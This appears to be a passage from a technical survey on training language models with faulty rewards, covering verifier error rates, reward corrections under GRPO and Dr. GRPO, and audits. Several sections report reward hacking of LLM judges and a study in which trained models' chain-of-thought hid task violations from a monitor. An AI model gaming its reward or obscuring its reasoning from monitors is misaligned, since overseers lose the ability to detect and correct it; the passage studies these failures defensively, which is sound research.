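The re-examined keys undermine the claim that models learn well from entirely wrong data, because at least a sixth of the supposedly wrong data was right. They don't affect experiments that start with correct verdicts and reverse some at random, such as those by Lv and colleagues. Zhu and Kang object to those experiments because real rule-based verifiers make the same error every time. The results still hold for random errors, but this limits how widely they apply.

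Moderate shares of wrong answer keys may also do little harm. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced correct keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which should be the most harmful kind of error. Accuracy stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% wrong keys. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science, but Llama models did worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Llama learned wrong maths answers about as easily as right ones, since its training reward on maths was nearly the same whatever the share of wrong keys.

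Gains on some tests are weak evidence of the reward's quality. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

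### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Some reward errors make no difference to training, and some speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how training shifts probability between answers that differ in quality. In the simplest case,

push towards an answer = its probability × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8. Training pushes the model towards an answer by its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.018 for the best answer and 0.16 for the mediocre one. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The best answer is then very rare and its reward is only 0.2 above average, so training makes almost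 no further progress. If the overseer wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1, only the best answer would become more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved by this error has no upper limit as the best answer's initial probability approaches zero.

They classify errors by their effect on learning:

| Reward error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the model learns the bad answer |
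| A bad answer that the model often gives gets a middling score | Harmful, because learning stalls |
| A wrong score is still below the model's initial average | None, unless the answer is the best one |
| An answer that the model almost never gives gets a wrong score | None |
| A mediocre answer that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be helpful |

The example assumes that learning one answer does not affect the others. In real models, what is learned on one question carries over to others, which is how phrases in 5% of OLMo's answers could spread. The proof that errors on rare answers are harmless also gives little protection in long training runs, because it covers only answers below a certain probability, and that limit shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

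The theory has a practical consequence for partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules at once. If one rule was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each rule could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. Partial credit is still useful when the model almost never gets everything right, since it would otherwise receive almost no reward.

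The classification also helps explain why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. They adjusted the usual measure, ranking accuracy, to ignore errors among answers scoring below the model's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

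### Reasoning that hides what the reward taught

Faulty rewards can also reduce the accuracy of a second overseer, a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tested how such a monitor performs when the reward contradicts the task. In this experiment, a positive is an output that earns the faulty reward by violating the task.

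They used three tasks:

- The model had to stay within a word limit, but the reward was for exceeding it.
- The model had to compare two answers that people liked equally, but the reward was for preferring the one by Gemini over the one by Claude.
- The model had to write code that passed every test, but the reward was for passing some tests and failing others.

Three open-weight models were trained on each task with a faulty reward, and control copies were trained with the correct one. The models trained on the faulty reward violated the task in 87% of their outputs, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor GPT-5.6 Luna, which was given the task and the reasoning but not the output, flagged only 18% of the violations. An older and weaker monitor did only slightly worse.

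In their reasoning, the models usually still discussed the task as stated. On the first task, they reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. Some of the coding models reduced their reasoning to phrases such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt also gave the reasoning from the first task to untrained models, which then exceeded the limit about as often as when the reasoning openly stated the goal of exceeding it. The reasoning often listed many topics to cover, which leads to a long answer without any mention of exceeding the limit.

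Neither the faulty reward nor the correct one depended on the reasoning, so the models had no incentive to deceive the monitor. But the faulty rewards had more severe errors than most real rewards do. On the word-limit task, for example, the overseer had a J of −1. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a reward with occasional errors would reduce the monitor's TPR.

Yan and Hewitt made the reasoning more informative without knowing what was wrong with the reward. They showed a language model some outputs with high and low rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They then repeated the training with that description in half of the prompts. The monitor's true positive rate rose from 0.18 to 0.85, but the monitor also raised more false alarms on the control models. The trained models still violated the task in 79% of their outputs.

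### Signs to watch during training

The average reward for yes/no verdicts is J × accuracy + FPR, by the formula for a reported rate. If the error rates are constant and J is above 0, the reward can rise only if accuracy does. So if the reward rises while audited accuracy stays flat or falls, the error rates have changed.

The audit is essential because the training record alone, even with every prompt, answer, verdict and update, isn't enough to determine whether the verifier accepts wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong but the verdicts are the same. Training proceeds identically in both cases, so an alarm based only on the record goes off equally often in both and has a J of 0.

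They also trained a small Qwen model to replace a string of digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were correct. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) audited real LLM judges every 25 training steps. The judges marked medical and science answers against lists of criteria, and a panel of three frontier models marked the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Of the criteria the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15%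 and 28% with no upward trend.

That share could also rise with constant error rates if the model were running out of real improvements to make. But the divergence between reward and panel score is harder to explain that way, and results on an independent medical benchmark were consistent with the panel scores. With the weak judge, the model's benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

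An audit that uses the same criteria as the reward can miss what the criteria leave out. Gupta and Joshi note that judges not shown the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, even when the trained model had been trained with the strong judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an overseer's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for that rise by having a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers every 20 steps. A constant bias in either judge doesn't change the gap between their scores over time, so only a widening gap is a warning sign.

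Developers can track a judge's error rates directly when a program can check the outcome. *VeriCUA* (2026) did this for two judges of agents that operate computer interfaces by comparing every verdict with the actual result. The judge trained for the job had a miss rate of 4.6%, compared with 10.0% for the judge that was only given instructions. The trained judge also had higher overall agreement with the actual results, but its lead shrank from 4.2 percentage points in the first half of training to 3.2 in the second.

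Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. In all four training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run. The proof by Moya and colleagues shows that such a signal can't provide a guarantee, but it can still be useful in practice.

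If gold labels are scarce, a developer can use them only on answers the overseer accepted. If the overseer's error rates stay constant, the share of accepted answers that are wrong should fall as the model improves. For the example overseer, it falls from 31% when the model is right 20% of the time to 3% when it is right 80% of the time. A share that stays level or rises while the reward climbs is a warning that the error rates have changed. With 200 audited answers at each checkpoint, a rise from 10% to 20% would be clear, but a rise from 10% to 15% could easily be chance.

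## Correcting rewards during training

As before, a positive is a correct answer. A developer who knows an overseer's TPR and FPR can make the overseer's rewards correct on average by applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to each verdict. How much this helps depends on the training algorithm, because GRPO completely cancels the simplest version of the adjustment.

### The unbiased reward

The correction subtracts the FPR from the verdict and divides by J:

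corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J

For the example overseer, a verdict of 1 becomes (1 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 1.125, and a verdict of 0 becomes −0.125. The average rewards are then

correct answer: 0.90 × 1.125 + 0.10 × (−0.125) = 1

wrong answer: 0.10 × 1.125 + 0.90 × (−0.125) = 0

The corrected rewards have the same averages as a perfect verifier's. But individual rewards are still wrong, and by slightly more than before, since an accepted wrong answer now earns 1.125 instead of 1. The reward's variance is TPR × (1 − TPR) / J² for a correct answer and FPR × (1 − FPR) / J² for a wrong one. Both are 0.14 for the example overseer, up from 0.09 without the correction. An overseer with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.40 would give rewards of 3 for accepted answers and −2 for rejected ones, with a variance of 6.

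The correction also adds no information about which verdicts are wrong. It gives all accepted answers one value and all rejected answers another, so the correlation between reward and truth, ρ, stays the same.

### From noisy labels to noisy rewards

The idea comes from work on classifiers that learn from partly wrong labels. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* how to correct the loss, the penalty that a classifier learns to minimise. With the example overseer's error rates, the corrected loss for a case labelled positive would be 1.125 times the loss for a positive minus 0.125 times the loss for a negative. The corrected loss again averages to what correct labels would give. On one synthetic data set, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong.

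Wang, Liu and Li (2018) applied the correction to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. They proved that the Q-learning algorithm still finds the best strategy with corrected rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/J², which is 1.6 for the example overseer and 25 for one with a J of 0.20. For rewards with more than two levels, they invert a table of error rates, as Lee and colleagues do for judges that give grades.

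One test used a game in which an agent earns +1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced. Errors changed some of these rewards to −1. If 70% were changed, the average reward would be −0.4 per step, so the agent would do best by letting the pole fall immediately. At a high noise level, one algorithm scored 17 out of 200 when trained on the uncorrected rewards and 186 when trained on corrected ones.

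Wang and colleagues could also estimate the error rates during training. The agent collects many rewards for the same action in the same situation, takes the most common one as true, and counts how often the others differ. In five Atari games, correcting rewards with these estimates raised average scores by 84.6% at a noise level of 0.1 and by 80.8% at 0.3, though at 0.3 it lowered the score in two of the games. Because the estimate relies on differences between repeated rewards, it misses errors that recur every time.

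### What GRPO cancels

In the pole game, the correction helps because it removes a constant that the errors add to every step's reward. GRPO already removes such constants by subtracting the group average, and it removes any rescaling by dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose the example overseer accepts two of eight answers. Without the correction, the accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73. The corrected rewards average 0.1875 and have a standard deviation of 0.541, so the advantage is

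(1.125 − 0.1875) / 0.541 = 1.73

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this happens with any constant shift and positive rescaling. The match is not quite exact because developers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026). The correction would matter if J were below 0, because it would reverse every advantage. Rad and colleagues show that when J is above 0, uncorrected GRPO already pushes the model in the right direction on average.

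Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation, keeps part of the correction, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. In the example, every advantage grows by a factor of 1/J, or 1.25, so an accepted answer's advantage rises from 0.75 to 0.94. With simple gradient updates, a developer could get the same result without knowing the error rates, by raising the learning rate by 25% and lowering the penalty β by 20%.

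For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation of the rewards with an estimate of what it would be without errors. They start from the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the overseer's errors contribute:

estimated true variance = variance of corrected rewards − average × TPR × (1 − TPR) / J² − (1 − average) × FPR × (1 − FPR) / J²

The average here is taken over the corrected rewards. In a large group, dividing by the square root of this estimate multiplies the advantages by 1/ρ. For the example overseer, that factor is 1.25 on questions the model gets right half the time, 2.0 at 5% accuracy and 3.9 at 1%. The factor is largest on the questions where errors had weakened the signal most, so a single change to the learning rate could not have the same effect.

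Small groups make the estimate unreliable. If the example overseer accepts one of 16 answers, the estimated variance is −0.04. A variance can't be negative, so El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative estimates with a small positive number. If that number were 0.01, the accepted answer's advantage would rise from 3.9 to 11.7. But an overseer with an FPR of 0.10 accepts one or two of every 16 wrong answers on average, so the accepted answer may well be wrong.

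### Gains with real reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates of two reward models on a fifth of GSM8K's training questions. They kept 747 correct answers and changed numbers in another 747 to make them wrong. The reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B had a J of 0.46, and AceMath-7B-RM had 0.59. The researchers then trained small models on the remaining questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

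| Algorithm and model | Reward model | No correction | Unbiased reward | Unbiased reward and adjusted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 74.9 | – |
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 70.9 | 73.2 | – |
| Dr. GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Dr. GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | 52.5 | 59.2 | – |
| GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
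| GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The largest gain was 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, Qwen gained 1.5 points and Llama gained 0.1.

The last two rows suggest how much results vary by chance. With GRPO, the unbiased reward alone should change nothing, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points in one case and rose by 0.8 in the other. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that the standard deviation also needs adjusting. But they also prove that the advantages are the same with and without the unbiased reward, so the fall is more likely due to chance or a detail of the software. The gains from the full correction, 2.7 and 2.8 points, are smaller than that fall. Gupta and Joshi also list the paper among those whose main results rest on single runs.

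The evidence for Dr. GRPO is stronger. The correction raised accuracy in all six comparisons with real reward models and in all 16 with artificial errors, where the gains ranged from 0.5 to 15.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gains. But with Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies the advantages by a constant, so the gains may show that the uncorrected runs had too low a learning rate or too strong a penalty. A fairer test would tune both settings for the uncorrected runs as well.

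The training setup also left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring clipping in a short test raised the accuracy of models trained without the correction by about 6 points, nearly as much as the correction's largest gain with real reward models. El Mansouri and colleagues report that the correction still helped when clipping was on.

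When errors were added artificially, Llama-3.2-1B sometimes did better with corrected rewards than with error-free ones, reaching 71.0% compared with 65.7%. The theory does not predict this, because the corrected updates match the error-free ones on average but are noisier. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in some games and suggested that the added noise makes the agent explore more.

### Backward and forward correction

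*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction is the unbiased reward. The forward correction reweights each answer in the update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier, and it requires only the miss rate. Both names come from earlier work on noisy labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* notes that the backward method in that work is the same as the unbiased-estimator method.

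A simple weight that meets the forward condition is the verdict minus the TPR. For the example overseer it works out as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Backward | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.80 |

With the forward weights, correct answers get an average weight of zero and wrong answers become less likely, which leaves more probability for the correct ones. The weights don't grow as J shrinks, because the formula doesn't divide by J. An overseer with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.40 gives forward weights of 0.4 and −0.6, compared with backward rewards of 3 and −2. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues found that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable at higher error rates.

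They estimate the miss rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the checker rejects 700 of 1,000 answers, and the small model rechecks 70 and finds 14 correct. That implies 140 wrongly rejected answers. If the 300 accepted answers are all correct, the miss rate is 140 / 440, or 32%. The estimate would be too low if some accepted answers were wrong, and too high if the small model often approved wrong answers.

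Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, training with the forward correction reached a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, they report gains of only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Uncorrected errors could also damage other abilities. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, dropped from 73.9 to 43.9.

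All three rows of the table would give identical advantages in GRPO, so a correction must be applied where normalisation can't cancel it. Gupta and Joshi say that both Cai's and El Mansouri's corrections come after group normalisation, but El Mansouri's algorithm corrects the rewards first and then omits or replaces the division by the standard deviation. If the forward weights replace the advantages, their constant part survives. It doesn't affect the average update, because a model cannot make all its answers less likely at once, but it does affect individual updates. For instance, a group in which the checker rejects every answer would still change the model, whereas in GRPO it would have no effect. With constant error rates, the average direction of the updates was already right, so any benefit must come from their size and variability.

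### Wrong rates and rates that vary

If the rates used in the correction are wrong, the average rewards are too:

average reward of a wrong answer = (actual FPR − assumed FPR) / assumed J

Suppose the example overseer's FPR rises to 0.30 during training, but the developer still corrects rewards using 0.10. Wrong answers then earn 0.25 on average instead of 0, while correct ones still earn 1. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the shift, so it would learn more slowly but in the right direction. An algorithm that doesn't compare answers with one another would keep the bias.

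When the overseer's error rates vary between questions, some questions get more weight in training than others. Suppose J is 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, and the developer divides by the average of 0.7. In Dr. GRPO, the expected reward gap between correct and wrong answers is then 1.29 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. Easy questions get 1.8 times the weight of hard ones, as they would without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of rates for all questions and suggest separate rates by difficulty as future work.

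Rates that vary between answers to the same question are more dangerous. Suppose a tenth of wrong answers contain a phrase that the overseer always accepts, and the overseer rejects all other wrong answers, so its FPR is still 0.10. Before the correction, wrong answers with the phrase earn 1 and correct answers earn 0.90 on average. After the correction, they earn 1.125 and 1, so the model still learns to use the phrase. Correcting with a different constant pair of rates would not change which kind of answer earns more, as long as the assumed J is positive. The forward correction also failed on the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang tested, where the errors differed from question to question. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither Cai's nor El Mansouri's method has been tested on an error that the model can learn to exploit.

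### Cleaning the labels of a reward model

Developers can also correct errors earlier, in the labels that a reward model learns from. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for process reward models, which judge each step of a solution. Here, a positive is a correct step.

Human labels for each step of a solution are expensive, so developers often have a model continue from a step several times and label the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. This method labels a wrong step correct if a continuation fixes the mistake, and labels a correct step wrong if every continuation goes wrong later. The error rates therefore depend on which model writes the continuations.

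Xie and colleagues correct the labels in two stages:

1. A language model reads each successful continuation and stops counting it as a success if a later step revised the step in question.
2. They train a reward model on the new labels, replace every label that differs strongly from its prediction with that prediction, and train again, repeating this several times.

The first stage raised the labels' agreement with human labels only slightly, from 66.5% to 69.3% for the kind of continuations used in training, but it had a much larger effect on the trained reward model. The table gives the model's F1 score on ProcessBench, which combines its accuracy on solutions with and without a mistake, and the accuracy of the answers it picked as the best of eight for each maths problem.

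| Labels | F1 on ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the first stage | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After both stages | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Most of the F1 gain came from catching more mistakes. On the school maths part of the test, the share of faulty solutions judged correctly rose from 33.2% to 65.5%, while the share for sound solutions rose only from 92.7% to 95.1%.

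Using the original reward model to choose among eight answers was worse than taking a single answer, which was right 72.7% of the time. The fully corrected reward model did about as well as a majority vote among the eight, which needs no reward model and scored 75.8%. Xie and colleagues did not use the reward model to train another model, so it is unknown how well it resists exploitation. This is a particular concern because the second stage changes only labels that differ from the reward model's predictions, so an error regular enough for the reward model to learn would stay in the labels.

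### Correction or better labels

Gold labels can be used to estimate error rates or to replace wrong verdicts, but only replacing verdicts raises ρ. Suppose the example overseer judges 10,000 answers from a model that is right 20% of the time.

| Use of gold labels | Labels needed | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant correction, or none | a few hundred, or none | 0.73 |
| Replace the verdict on every rejected answer | 7,400 | 0.80 |
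| Replace the verdict on every accepted answer | 2,600 | 0.94 |

Checking the accepted answers takes less work and is more useful here. If the model were right 80% of the time, that would be true of checking the rejected answers instead. Even then, it would still be worth checking some accepted answers, because any exploit of the overseer will be among them.

The 1,494 questions El Mansouri used for calibration could have provided exact rewards instead. With AceMath as the reward model, exact rewards on these questions, a fifth of the total, would raise the average J from 0.59 to 0.67. The paper doesn't compare this use with calibration.

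Checks that need less compute can also work. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a small verifier that rechecks answers only when a rule-based checker has rejected them. It corrects wrong rejections instead of estimating how common they are. Using it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. These gains are at least as large as Cai's with real verifiers, although the experiments differed. A more accurate verifier doesn't always help so much. Another verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but added only 0.8 points when used for rewards.

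If a model can exploit a judge's errors, a developer can retrain the judge on the exploits. In one experiment in the survey, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. A new search still found text that the retrained judges wrongly accepted in 9% to 31% of cases.

Random gold audits can correct even systematic errors without any estimate of the error rates. As in prediction-powered inference, the developer adds the error found in each audited answer, scaled up to represent the answers that nobody audited:

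reward of an audited answer = verdict + (gold label − verdict) / share audited

If reviewers audit a random 10% of answers, a wrong answer that the overseer always accepts earns 1 when it isn't audited and −9 when it is, so its average reward is 0. But its reward has a variance of 9, which the developer can reduce by auditing more answers. The average is also only guaranteed to be correct if the training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

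Without that scaling, audits have to be frequent. Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors in an arithmetic verifier, also tried replacing it with a perfect one at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that using the perfect verifier every ten steps turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. A wrong answer with the accepted keyword earns 0.9 on average when the perfect verifier is used every ten steps. When it is used every second step, the average falls to 0.5, but the models still kept writing the keyword.
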